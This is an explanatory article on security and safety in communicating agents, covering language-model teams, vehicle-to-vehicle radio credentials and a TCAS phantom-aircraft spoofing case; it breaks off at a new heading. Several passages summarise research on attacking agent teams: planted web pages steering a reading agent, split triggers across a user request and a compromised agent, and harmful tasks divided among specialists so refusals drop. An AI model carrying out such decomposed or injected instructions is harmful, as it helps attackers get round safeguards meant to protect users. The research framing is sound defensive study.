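# Communication between AI agents: what it adds to safety and what it exposes to attack

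## Agents, shared channels and the points where an attacker can enter

AI agents are automated systems that observe, decide and act with some autonomy, and they communicate by exchanging information. Cars that broadcast their position by radio do this, as do software assistants that split a job between them. Communication lets an agent act on things it has not observed itself, such as a car hidden behind a lorry or a web page that another program has read. It also lets anyone who can insert false or hostile material into the exchange influence agents that they could not reach directly.

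An *agent* may be a vehicle or a program built on a language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Such programs often have tools for searching the web or running code. A *shared channel* is any medium through which one agent's output becomes another agent's input, such as radio or a file that one agent writes and another reads a week later. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-agent systems to include both agents that send each other messages and agents that interact by changing a shared environment. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model groups, counts the participants that others can address separately, regardless of how many models are involved. Two agents that run on the same model therefore count as two. A program that puts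 one question to a model five times and keeps the most common answer counts as one.

### Cars at a junction and a software team

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, described the basic design for cars in 2014, when it was preparing a rule to require it in new vehicles. Each car broadcasts a "basic safety message" with its speed, heading and location up to ten times a second, over roughly 300 metres. Engineers call this vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, or V2X when traffic signals and other equipment take part. The radio signal can reach around corners and past other vehicles, so a car approaching a junction can receive messages from another that its cameras and radar cannot detect. Its computer works out whether the two are likely to collide and, if so, warns the driver. At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres between messages, which leaves little time to check each one. SAE International's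 *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), the latest revision of a standard first issued in 2006, sets out common formats so that cars of different makes can read one another's messages.

A team of three language-model agents might share a programming job. One reads the web, one plans the work and hands out tasks, and one writes and runs code. They send each other messages in ordinary prose. A car's message has a few fields with fixed meanings, so a receiver can immediately reject a speed of 900 km/h. A paragraph from the reading agent can mix a finding, a guess and a request without marking which is which. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count this free-form communication among the differences between modern multi-agent systems and older distributed ones. The three agents may have the same owner, or they may belong to different firms and connect through standards such as the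 Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A).

### Who sees what

Channels differ in who receives the traffic, and therefore in who could notice that something is wrong with it.

| Form of channel | What it makes visible | Among cars | In the software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Everyone in reach receives the same message | A basic safety message | A post in a chat that all three agents read |
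| Direct message | Only the sender and the addressee see it | One car sends camera data to the car behind | The reader sends its findings to the coder |
| Coordinator | The coordinator sees all traffic, and each other member sees only what the coordinator passes on | A roadside unit collects positions and issues warnings | The planner gives each agent its part of the job |
| Common record or memory | Anyone with access can read it, including members that join later | A shared map of hazards | A notes file that every agent reads and edits |

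On a broadcast channel, a false report reaches many receivers at once, but some of them may be able to see the place it describes and contradict it. Direct messages remove that check and let a dishonest sender tell different agents different things. When a coordinator assigns the work, a specialist may never learn what its task is for. In a shared record, a false entry can keep misleading readers long after its author has left.

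Users never see much of this traffic. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private information it carries. The study used 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, each with a set of confidential fields, only a few of which the task required. It counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared in a channel. In systems with a coordinator and workers, 27.2% of final answers leaked, compared with 68.8% of messages between agents and 46.7% of shared memory. A single agent leaked in 43.2% of its final answers, so the team's answers leaked less often even though private information spread further inside the system. In about 42% of the team's runs, the leak occurred only in internal channels, so an audit of the final answer would have missed it. The counting rule is strict, since a needless disclosure to another agent under the same owner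 does less harm than one to a stranger, and all five models date from 2024. Neither limitation changes the fact that internal channels are less visible to users than final answers.

### Where the attacker stands

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker. An outsider controls something the group takes in from the world, such as the text of a web page that the reading agent opens or a false speed-limit sign that the cars' cameras pick up. An ordinary user abuses a legitimate way of giving the group input, for instance by asking the software team for a harmful program or reporting a traffic jam that does not exist. A member attacker controls one or more participants, such as a car with valid credentials and altered software. The fourth kind of attacker controls shared infrastructure, which in the software team means the coordinator, the memory store or the monitoring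 system, and among cars would include the authority that issues their credentials.

These positions describe where an attacker's influence begins, but they don't show how much the attacker can do from there. An attacker who controls the agent that runs code can do more than one who controls the agent that reads web pages, though both count as members. Attackers can change position too. If an outsider's planted web page steers the reading agent, the outsider has in effect gained a member, which is now a *compromised agent*, one that an attacker controls or has steered. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, in which a compromised agent hands a task to a peer and so uses tools that it could not use itself. An outsider can also try to pass for a member, as when someone at the roadside transmits under a real car's identity.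 Whether this works depends on how the other cars check identity.

An attacker can also hold two positions at once. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, placed a trigger in a user's request and a hidden template in one compromised remote agent. Each looked harmless alone, and the harmful behaviour appeared only when the system routed them to the same place. Neither filters that inspect text for attacks nor restrictions on tools reliably stopped the attack. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest planning for the worst case usually assumed in computer security, in which a single adversary controls all compromised members.

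### Five questions about one message

Suppose the reading agent tells the coding agent that the maintainers of a software library have released a patch for the bug it is working on, and asks it to install the patch before running the tests. The coding agent can ask who sent the message, whether it is true, whether it tries to give a command, what authority it carries, and whether it is independent of what the other agents have said.

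A digital signature may establish that the reading agent sent the message. It covers the message's wording but not the web page behind it, where somebody may have planted the announcement. Even if the announcement is accurate and the repair exists, that alone is no reason to carry out the accompanying request. Yet agents cannot ignore all requests, because the team could then do no work. The coding agent therefore needs to know whether the reading agent may order an installation. If the user granted that right, the order is legitimate, but this does not establish that the repair is genuine.

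The planning agent may then write to the coding agent to confirm the news. If the planning agent heard it from the reading agent, both messages come from the same source. If it found the announcement on an unrelated site, the coding agent has better evidence that the repair exists, but this has no bearing on who may order an installation.

Computer security has long separated authentication, which establishes who a party is, from access control, which determines what that party may do. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments leave even an agent's identity unclear, because they let agents act under the credentials of a human user or an existing service account. When several agents pass a task along, the records may not show which agent did what.

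When cars exchange messages at a junction, a valid certificate shows that a recognised device sent the message, but not that the position it reports is correct. A basic safety message contains no request, yet a report of hard braking ahead can make the following driver brake as surely as an order would, so a receiver that looks only for commands would miss a false report. If cars pass on one another's sightings, three reports of an obstacle may all come from one camera, and a receiver that counts reports would overestimate the evidence for the obstacle.

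### When the group is part of the failure

Agents in a group can fail for reasons unrelated to their interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure. Where possible, they identify the role by removing the link between the agents and checking whether the failure persists, changes in size or disappears. Most of the evaluations they audited lack the comparison needed to support the evaluation's claim.

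An *inherited* failure stays largely the same when the link between agents is removed. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report a possible example in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave harmful tasks to the language model GPT-4o, both as a single agent and in teams, with the attacker in the position of an ordinary user. The single agent completed two of 44 tasks (4.5%) on a simulated desktop, as did a team in which a coordinator wrote the plan and one other agent carried it out. Two completions each is thin evidence that nothing changed, and the team left fewer harmful tasks half done (three, against eight for the single agent).

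*Amplified* failures can happen to a single agent but become more likely, more far-reaching or longer-lasting in a group. On 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, GPT-4o alone completed 10%. A coordinator with four specialists, each restricted to one kind of browser action, completed 31%, and refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 45%. Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to splitting up the request, because a specialist instructed to click a button has little information from which to recognise the harm. The effect depends heavily on the model. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks under every division of roles, so stronger safety training can apparently offset much of the effect.

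Some failures arise only when components are combined, and Yang and colleagues call these *composition-induced*. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes one agent that can match customer numbers to names, another that has records of what each customer bought, and a third that holds insurance claims. Each gives a truthful answer that reveals little. Together the answers show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart, which no single agent had enough information to reveal. When the agents holding the data relied on ordinary step-by-step reasoning to decide what to disclose, the attacking agent extracted the sensitive fact in more than 60% of cases. The experimenters had given the attacking agent a correct plan of what to ask, so the figure is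 closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how often such attacks would succeed.

The remaining role, which they call *structurally multi-agent*, concerns properties that one agent cannot have. Seven agents that decide by vote are an example. A classical guarantee from distributed computing holds only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a group of seven can have at most two dishonest members. Removing the interaction would not test this, because a lone agent has no vote to corrupt. The comparison has to keep the group and vary something within it, such as the number of dishonest members.

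Schroeder de Witt and colleagues centre their definition of multi-agent security on threats that emerge or grow when agents interact, whether through messages or a shared environment. The definition also covers defences against those threats, the design of secure protocols, and agents' dealings with people and institutions. It includes the tradeoffs between security, performance and coordination, so making a group safe by leaving its members barely able to work together would not solve the problem.

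The browser experiment shows such a tradeoff, which sharing the full history among agents largely removed. When the four specialists talked directly to one another without a coordinator, completed harmful tasks dropped to 7%, below the single agent's rate, but success on 42 ordinary tasks also dropped, from 97.6% under the coordinator to 81%. Hagag and colleagues then let each of these agents read the full shared history. Ordinary success rose to 97.6%, and harmful completions stayed low at 8%. That layout lost its advantage on programming tasks, where it completed 20.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 17.5% for the team with a coordinator. A chain in which each agent saw only its predecessor's output completed 42.5%.

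## What agents gain in safety by communicating

The *safety gain* of a channel is the harm expected without it minus the harm expected with it, assuming that every member of the group is honest. This is written G = E[H without] − E[H with], where H is harm and E is the average over the situations the group may encounter, weighted by likelihood. The agents, their task and their other equipment are the same in both cases. If a town expects 100 junction crashes a year, and radios would prevent 40 of them but cause five new ones through mistaken warnings, the gain is 35 crashes a year.

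Honest members can still be wrong. A car's satellite receiver may get its position wrong by several metres, and a language-model agent may misread a page and pass on the mistake. G can therefore be negative even without an attacker. Even when G is positive, a better camera or a more capable model might have prevented the same harm.

### A hidden car at a junction

Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). A building stands on the corner between them, with its walls 10 metres from each car's path. If the cars are equally far from the crossing, the building blocks their view of each other until each is 20 metres away from it, about 1.4 seconds before they collide. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop. A sharper camera or a longer-range radar would not help,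 because the building blocks both.

Now suppose both cars broadcast basic safety messages, and the first one gets through when each car is 50 metres from the crossing, about 71 metres from the other. That is well within the radios' nominal range, which leaves a margin for the building to weaken the signal. The receiving computer projects both paths forward, calculates that the cars will reach the crossing together in 3.6 seconds, and warns the driver. If this takes half a second, the driver still has 43 metres to stop.

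Engineers call this application intersection movement assist. A related one, left turn assist, warns a driver who is about to turn across the path of an oncoming car, which the driver may not see behind a waiting lorry.

### What NHTSA expected, and what became of the mandate

In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, NHTSA's assessment of whether the technology was ready, Harding, Powell and colleagues (2014) estimated that these two applications could prevent 25,000 to 592,000 crashes and save 49 to 1,083 lives a year in the United States once the entire fleet had the equipment.

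The analysts began with a target population, the crashes that each warning could in principle address. They estimated the benefits using a simulation tool from the Volpe Center, a federal transport research institute, and considered several scenarios for how the technology would be introduced. *Estimation of Safety Benefits for Heavy-Vehicle Crash Warning Applications* also starts with a baseline, police-reported crashes involving at least one heavy vehicle.

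The top of NHTSA's range for crashes is almost 24 times the bottom, so the estimate is much better evidence that a gain exists than of how large it is. At least one trade article, *Revving Up V2V* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2014), gave only the upper figures, "up to" 592,000 crashes and 1,083 lives.

NHTSA also had evidence from a road trial, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, in which ordinary drivers used cars with the radios. The devices exchanged messages with relatively few problems. Harding and colleagues judged the prototype warnings effective but unfinished. Left turn assist, for example, came on only when the driver used the turn signal, and many drivers in dedicated turning lanes don't signal. False warnings also still needed fixing, and any crashes they caused would have to be subtracted from the safety gain.

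In 2014 NHTSA gave advance notice of a rule that would require vehicle-to-vehicle communication in new cars and light trucks, and it formally proposed the rule in January 2017. The proposal relied on a radio band that the Federal Communications Commission was already considering opening to Wi-Fi devices in 2014, a risk that Harding and colleagues had flagged. In 2020 the commission gave 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to uses such as Wi-Fi and chose a different radio technology for the rest. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023, which left the choice to carmakers and their customers.

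### Why partial adoption gives so little

This kind of warning works only if both cars have a radio. If cars meet at random and a share p of them have radios, both cars can communicate in p × p of all meetings. With 30% of cars equipped, that is 9%. About 71% of cars need radios before half of all pairs can communicate, and at 90% almost one pair in five still cannot.

If NHTSA's estimates shrink in proportion, 30% adoption would prevent about 2,250 to 53,000 crashes and save between 4 and 97 lives a year. This assumes that equipped cars are as likely as others to be in the relevant crashes and are spread evenly across the country. If half the country's towns had 60% of their cars equipped and the other half had none, the national average would still be 30%, but both cars would have radios in 18% of local meetings instead of 9%. A city that equips its buses, taxis and delivery vans together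 could therefore see benefits well before the country does.

Low adoption also discourages individual buyers. The first person to buy a radio gets no warnings from other cars, and at 30% adoption an equipped driver gets them in only 30% of encounters. A camera works from the first day and detects cars of any age. Harding and colleagues put the cost of the radio and its supporting systems at about $341 to $350 per vehicle in 2020. Much of the benefit goes to other drivers, which is the usual economic argument for a mandate.

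### Borrowing another car's sensors

*Collaborative perception* eases the adoption problem because a car can report other objects as well as itself. For example, a van with a camera can detect an old car that has no radio or other special equipment, and broadcast that car's position to a third vehicle that can't see it because a building is in the way.

Suppose three bystanders can see the hidden car, and each vehicle has the equipment with probability 30%. The endangered driver gets a warning if the driver's car can receive one (30%) and the hidden car or at least one bystander can send it (1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%). This happens in about 23% of cases, compared with 9% when cars report only themselves. A roadside unit with its own camera would raise the figure to 30%, since only the receiving car would need a radio. These figures are upper limits because they assume that every equipped bystander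 detects the car and that every message arrives.

Vehicles can share perception at three levels of detail. Raw camera or laser data preserves the most information but needs a very fast link. A list of detected objects is small but leaves out any trace of objects the sender's software missed. Many systems therefore send intermediate output from the sender's neural network, which the receiver combines with its own before deciding what is there. This can turn faint evidence from two viewpoints into a detection that neither car would have made alone.

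All three require the receiver to place the sender's data correctly on its own map. If the data arrives late, a moving car is no longer where the data places it, and if the sender misjudges its own position, everything it reports is shifted. These errors can put a real car in the wrong lane even when the sender is honest, and a dishonest sender can falsify other data besides its own position.

### Do language-model agents correct one another?

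Software agents on a team may also see different things, but their designers usually hope that one agent will notice another's mistake as well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test of this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The revised study covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six task sets ranging from financial analysis to software repair. Single agents and teams received the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so a team could not outperform a single agent simply by doing more work.

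In one design, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In others, they debated as peers, reported to a coordinator that checked their work, or did both.

| Design | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the logs | Errors due to failed coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Separate agents, no channel between them | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
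| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Coordinator that checks the work | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Coordinator and peer messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 indirectly, from the amount of text in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They estimated that the number of failed tasks grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not have grown 17-fold in uncoordinated teams, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of tasks. The measure also did not significantly predict performance once they had accounted for the other features of a team.

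*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple model to show how a coordinator can contain errors. In the model, each agent does one part of a job and errs independently, and any uncaught error spoils the result. With four agents that each err 10% of the time, the job fails in 34% of cases. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to just under 10%. The improvement depends entirely on how many errors the coordinator catches and on whether it adds any of its own.

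Kim and colleagues found that designs with some form of checking reduced the rate of factual errors by an average of 22.7% relative to a single agent, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. The rate of omitting facts that the agents had already established was 8.3% with a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. When agents could not communicate with each other, errors rose by 4.6%.

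If we use completed tasks as a proxy for avoided harm, the channel helps by the definition of G. The same kind of team solves 37.0% of tasks without it and 46.3% with a coordinator. But a single agent solves 46.6%, so the messages mostly recover the performance lost by dividing the work.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator solved 63.1% of tasks and a single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study company filings while another followed the news. But agents that could not communicate with each other also did at least 57% better than the single agent, so most of the gain came from dividing the work and a smaller part from communication. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a single agent solved 56.8% of tasks, a coordinated team 28.2% and agents working separately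 17.0%. In the logs, one agent looked up a recipe that was instantly available and another checked an inventory that everyone could see, before a third did the only necessary work.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of a set of tasks. This threshold held for 15 of 16 later combinations of model and task set. It is still best treated as a rule of thumb, because the statistical term behind it was no longer significant when they accounted for having data from only six sets of tasks.

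### Facts that never reach the group

A team can use only the information its members choose to mention, and newer experiments show that this is a serious limit. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also held facts of its own, and the right choice became clear only when the agents combined them. The agents held a discussion and then voted.

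Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups running the other models did so in between 17% and 36%, in 400 trials per model where chance was 50%. The facts the agents had in common pointed to the wrong choice from the start, so discussion did not necessarily make the lower-scoring groups worse, but it usually failed to correct them. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence. They had difficulty volunteering a private fact, or giving weight to one when three other agents appeared to agree.

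Checking can also fail. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a catalogue of failures in agent teams, of which incomplete checks account for 8.2% and incorrect checks for 9.1%. Meiklejohn considers failures between agents the hardest to repair, because better instructions do not give an agent an accurate idea of what information the other agents need.

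The results look better when agents search for things that are easy to verify. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings, with a separate agent making the final decision. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds lay outside the code assigned to the separate agents, and within that code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Communicating therefore mostly helped the agents decide where to look. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so anyone who wanted the software to be safe would have had good reason to use both methods.

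A later test by the same company produced a larger difference. The company hid 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code, according to *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. A single agent found 14 to 27 of them per run, while a workflow in which a lead agent distributed the work found 66. Such a workflow can run up to 1,000 agents in parallel, so some of the improvement may come from the additional computing. Several agents that never communicated might also have found more bugs together than any one of them found alone.

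### A team of 1,000

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic kept a far larger group of agents on task. A thousand agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They had 60 statements to prove and started with 47 smaller results from an earlier version of the proof. They finished in 28.7 hours. Dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days to produce the earlier version, which required three times as much generated text.

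The first attempts in that earlier project failed because agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform that recorded which statements depended on which others solved this problem. The team of 1,000 instead used an ordinary shared database, in which agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. Each agent had its own virtual machine because, on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with only 100 agents had to stop or restart when memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

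Most important for reliability, the agents didn't have to trust each other's proofs. An agent could write a mistaken note or pursue a hopeless idea, but Lean would reject any invalid step in a proof. In the coordinator model's terms, the share of errors caught was close to 100%, at least for errors of logic. Few other jobs have a checker like this. A team summarizing the news or planning a building must rely on the kind of peer review that worked very unevenly in the other experiments.

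Anthropic also used safeguards that did not depend on the agents' messages. The machines had no internet access, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin calls the project a toy experiment. It shows that a large team can be productive within such limits, but not how much communication contributed to the result, because no single agent or team without communication attempted the same task.

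### Better sensors, or one stronger agent

Cars can get some of these safety gains more simply, by using on-board sensors to prevent some of the same crashes. Sensors can detect vehicles that have no radios, and they also help with dangers that don't involve other cars, such as drifting off the road. *Crash and injury prevention estimates for intersection driver assistance systems* (2019) reconstructed 501 American left-turn crashes to estimate how well 30 designs of in-car assistance could prevent them. A good sensor may be enough when the oncoming car is in plain view.

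On-board sensing cannot replace the radio when a building blocks the view. NHTSA chose its two applications for this reason, as examples of benefits beyond those of cameras and on-board sensors. The remaining alternative is to drive more slowly. If both cars in the example approached at 40 km/h, their drivers would have just enough room to stop within the 20 metres they can see. That protects everyone, including people in old cars, but each driver loses a little time at every blind corner. Part of the radio's benefit is therefore that it lets cars travel faster with the same safety.

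For language models, the objection is harder to answer. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) had two recent models build 50 web applications, both alone and as teams with a lead agent and up to five helpers at a time. The score was the share of each application's functions that passed a test, so it measured quality, not harm. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of four comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement. In that comparison, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol at medium effort rose from 77.6% alone to 84.9% as a team. The same model reached 89% alone at maximum effort, though it cost $4.82 per application, compared with $3.07 for the team. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, alone at medium effort, scored 91.5% for $4.08, slightly above Sol's best team, which cost much more. Each setup ran only once, but nothing in these results suggests that a team should be the first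 choice for such work. The model makers appear to accept this, and Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explains when developers should use fewer helpers.

One strong agent can replace a group of communicating agents only if it can get all the information. In the voting experiment it could, and it beat every group. But a single agent can't always replace a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent, because their owners may be unwilling or legally unable to share records. Two cars from different makers are in the same position when each sees something important that the other can't. In these cases, the agents must either exchange messages or act on less information.

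## Who sent the message: spoofing, false identities and authentication

Two cars from different makers that meet at a blind corner may never have communicated before, so each has to decide within a fraction of a second whether a message came from a real car. An attacker can exploit this by posing as a real car, without taking over any member of the group.

*Spoofing* means sending a message under an identity that is not the sender's own, as when someone on the pavement transmits as a particular blue van. *Alteration in transit* means changing the content of a message after its true sender has sent it, so that the van reports 30 km/h but the receiver reads 90. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many independent participants. For example, an attacker in a single parked car could transmit as 20 cars and make an empty road appear jammed. The attacker doesn't need to steal anyone's identity,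 and all 20 identities may be valid, so a check that catches all spoofing can still miss a Sybil attack.

### How a car signs its messages

A *digital signature* protects against both spoofing and alteration. The sending car holds a secret number, its private key, and gives out a matching public key. Its computer condenses each message into a short fingerprint and uses the private key to turn that into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If an attacker changes even one digit of the message, the signature no longer matches, and nobody without the private key can make one that does. An attacker could still record a genuine message and send it again later, which is one reason a basic safety message includes the time.

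The receiver also has to know whose key it is. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an issuing authority, that a public key belongs to a recognised device. A higher authority vouches for the issuing authority, and so on up to a root authority, whose key the car received in a secure setting before it went on the road.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the credential system that carmakers developed for the United States. Each car has a long-lived enrolment certificate, which it presents only to the credential system. In traffic, it signs its messages with *pseudonym certificates*, which contain no real-world identifier. It has at least 20 of these for each week and switches between them, for example every five minutes. This makes it hard for an eavesdropper with receivers in two distant places to tell that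 the same car passed both. Europe's system has similar parts under other names, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022).

The design also allows for the failure of a root authority, which a group of "electors" can vote to replace. With 2n + 1 electors, the system can tolerate the loss of n. If there are five, three honest ones are enough to repair the system without recalling any cars.

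### The load on the system and on each car

At full size, the US system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year, or 20 a week for each of 300 million vehicles. The largest comparable system that Brecht and colleagues knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion.

The system can make certificates in advance, but a car has to check signatures as messages arrive. If 100 nearby cars each send ten messages a second, it has to check 1,000 signatures a second. It could save work by checking only the messages that would lead to a warning, but its picture of the traffic would then include cars it had never verified.

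Signatures also take up radio capacity. At 64 bytes each, 1,000 signatures a second use about 0.5 of the channel's 6 megabits per second. A large enough quantum computer could break these signatures, and replacing them would take much more capacity. ML-DSA, a replacement that the US government has standardised, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature, so the same traffic would require 19 megabits per second, three times what the channel can carry. Engineers are still working on the transition. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) proposes that the US system use hybrid certificates, which usually pair a conventional signature with a quantum-resistant one.

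### Cancelling a car's credentials

If someone hacks a car, the system has to cancel all its remaining certificates. A car with a three-year supply has 3,120 of them, and by design they have nothing visible in common. Adding each one would make the list of cancelled certificates far too long.

Brecht and colleagues solve this with a *linkage value* in every certificate, which the system calculates from two secret seeds held by separate authorities. Every week each authority derives a new seed from the old one, using a function that is practically impossible to reverse. To revoke a car, the system publishes the car's two current seeds. Every other car can then calculate its linkage values for that week and all later weeks and reject its messages. Nobody can use the seeds to work out where the car drove in earlier weeks.

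Two cars could receive the same linkage value by chance. Brecht and colleagues expect this to happen about once a year, assuming 250 million cars that each use 40 certificates a week. With the 300 million vehicles and 20 certificates used elsewhere in their paper, it would happen about once every five years. The match would matter only if the system revoked one of the two cars.

Storage is a tighter limit. Each car must have room to list at least 10,000 revoked devices, which takes about 400 kilobytes but covers only one vehicle in 30,000. If the system had to revoke 1% of 250 million cars, the list would have 2.5 million entries and take up about 100 megabytes. Cars with the minimum storage would have to keep only the most relevant entries, such as those for nearby or especially dangerous devices, and could accept messages from the other revoked devices.

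Revocation also takes time. Other cars have to notice something odd and report it, an authority has to investigate, and the new revocation list has to reach other cars. In one simulation that Brecht and colleagues cite, a list sent from a single roadside unit spread across the Zurich area within a few hours as cars passed it to one another. A receiver continues to accept the hacked car's signatures until it has the list.

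### Privacy against accountability

An attacker who controls one car's radio can use all 20 of the car's current pseudonyms at once and appear as 20 cars with valid signatures. A single permanent certificate would prevent this, but anyone with receivers along the road could then record where each driver goes. The alternatives that Brecht and colleagues discuss have other drawbacks.

| Design | Cars one device can imitate at once | Can an eavesdropper track the car? | Main cost |
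|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent certificate | 1 | Yes, for as long as the car uses it | Drivers lose their privacy |
| A new certificate every five minutes, with no overlap | 1 | With difficulty | 105,120 certificates a year, more than 95% of them unused |
| 20 certificates, all valid for the same week | 20 | Within the week, if the car reuses one | Sybil attacks |
| Frequent renewal online, with no overlap | 1 | With difficulty | The car needs a frequent network connection |

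The Safety Pilot, NHTSA's road trial, used the five-minute design. Most of its certificates go unused because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day, and a three-year supply would need too much expensive storage. Frequent renewal would also let the system refuse new certificates to a misbehaving car without sending a revocation list to everyone else, but Brecht and colleagues did not think cars would be online often enough.

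They chose the weekly batch and added a way to trace Sybil attacks afterwards. An authority that investigates suspicious messages can ask a linkage authority whether two certificates belong to the same device, and the answer can be just yes or no. No single organisation can link a car's pseudonyms, although two that broke the rules together might be able to. The check can reveal that 20 phantom cars were one device, but it comes too late to prevent a driver from braking for them.

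A risk assessment for the US design concluded that attacks would not make collisions more likely than they would be without the system. The greater danger was that drivers would switch the radios off after too many false warnings. This conclusion assumed that messages could only warn the driver, not control the car. If cars brake automatically in response to messages, a false message could cause a rear-end crash that would not have happened without the radio.

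### A safety system without signatures

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has protected aircraft since the 1980s without authenticating any of its messages. It works independently of air traffic control and prevents many mid-air collisions every year, according to Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*. An aircraft sends a radio query to a neighbour, whose transponder waits 128 microseconds and replies. The first aircraft reads the neighbour's altitude from the reply and calculates its distance R from the total time ΔT:

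R = (c/2) × (ΔT − 128 µs), where c is the speed of light.

If the two aircraft are getting dangerously close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as an order to climb or descend. Pilots must follow it immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

The distance measurement gave TCAS some protection. A sender can lie about its altitude, but to seem closer than it is, it has to answer sooner than a real transponder would. For years, researchers' radio equipment was too slow to do this. Longo and colleagues wrote software that answered reliably after about 100 microseconds, 28 less than the standard delay. Radio waves travel 4.2 km and back in 28 microseconds, so an attacker up to 4.2 km away can make a phantom aircraft appear right next to the target.

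They tested this on certified aircraft equipment inside a shielded box. In 200 trials with a stationary phantom, the resolution advisory came within 20 seconds. An airliner at cruising speed covers the 4.2 km in about 16 seconds, and they estimated an 80% chance of success against it. But airliners cruise roughly ten kilometres up, beyond the reach of such an attacker on the ground. The realistic targets are aircraft climbing or approaching an airport, which fly more slowly and give the attacker more time. The box contained no competing radio traffic, and a real attacker would need a powerful transmitter and precise knowledge of the aircraft's position. In a simpler attack, they impersonated a ground station and switched off resolution advisories altogether.

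The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, responded in January 2025 with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. Operators can fix the ground-station flaw by upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. No fix was available for the phantom-aircraft flaw. CISA judged both flaws "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting".

Less than six weeks later, on 1 March, pilots near Washington's Reagan National Airport received alerts about aircraft that did not exist. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote in a letter that there had been ten resolution advisories and three aborted landings, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system operating outside agreed limits. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head confirmed a similar account at a Senate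 hearing, but the Secret Service told Flying that it had not tested such a system in the area that day.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, argue that the evidence fits a deliberate attack from the ground. They analysed 110 messages that eight aircraft broadcast during their advisories. The phantom was almost always reported at 2,300 feet, usually within a few hundred metres of the aircraft, but no pilot saw it, even though visibility was good. No fixed position matched all the measured distances, so the object either moved with each aircraft or gave false distances. In a laboratory, the researchers imitated an older type of transponder and made it seem 1.9 km closer than it was. This makes a ground transmitter plausible but does not establish intent. The official account also involves a ground transmitter, and the researchers suggest that a counter-drone system might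 create phantom traffic on purpose to keep aircraft out of a restricted zone. On either account, phantom aircraft set off alerts in real cockpits, which makes the agency's reassurance hard to accept.

### Why TCAS cannot simply add signatures

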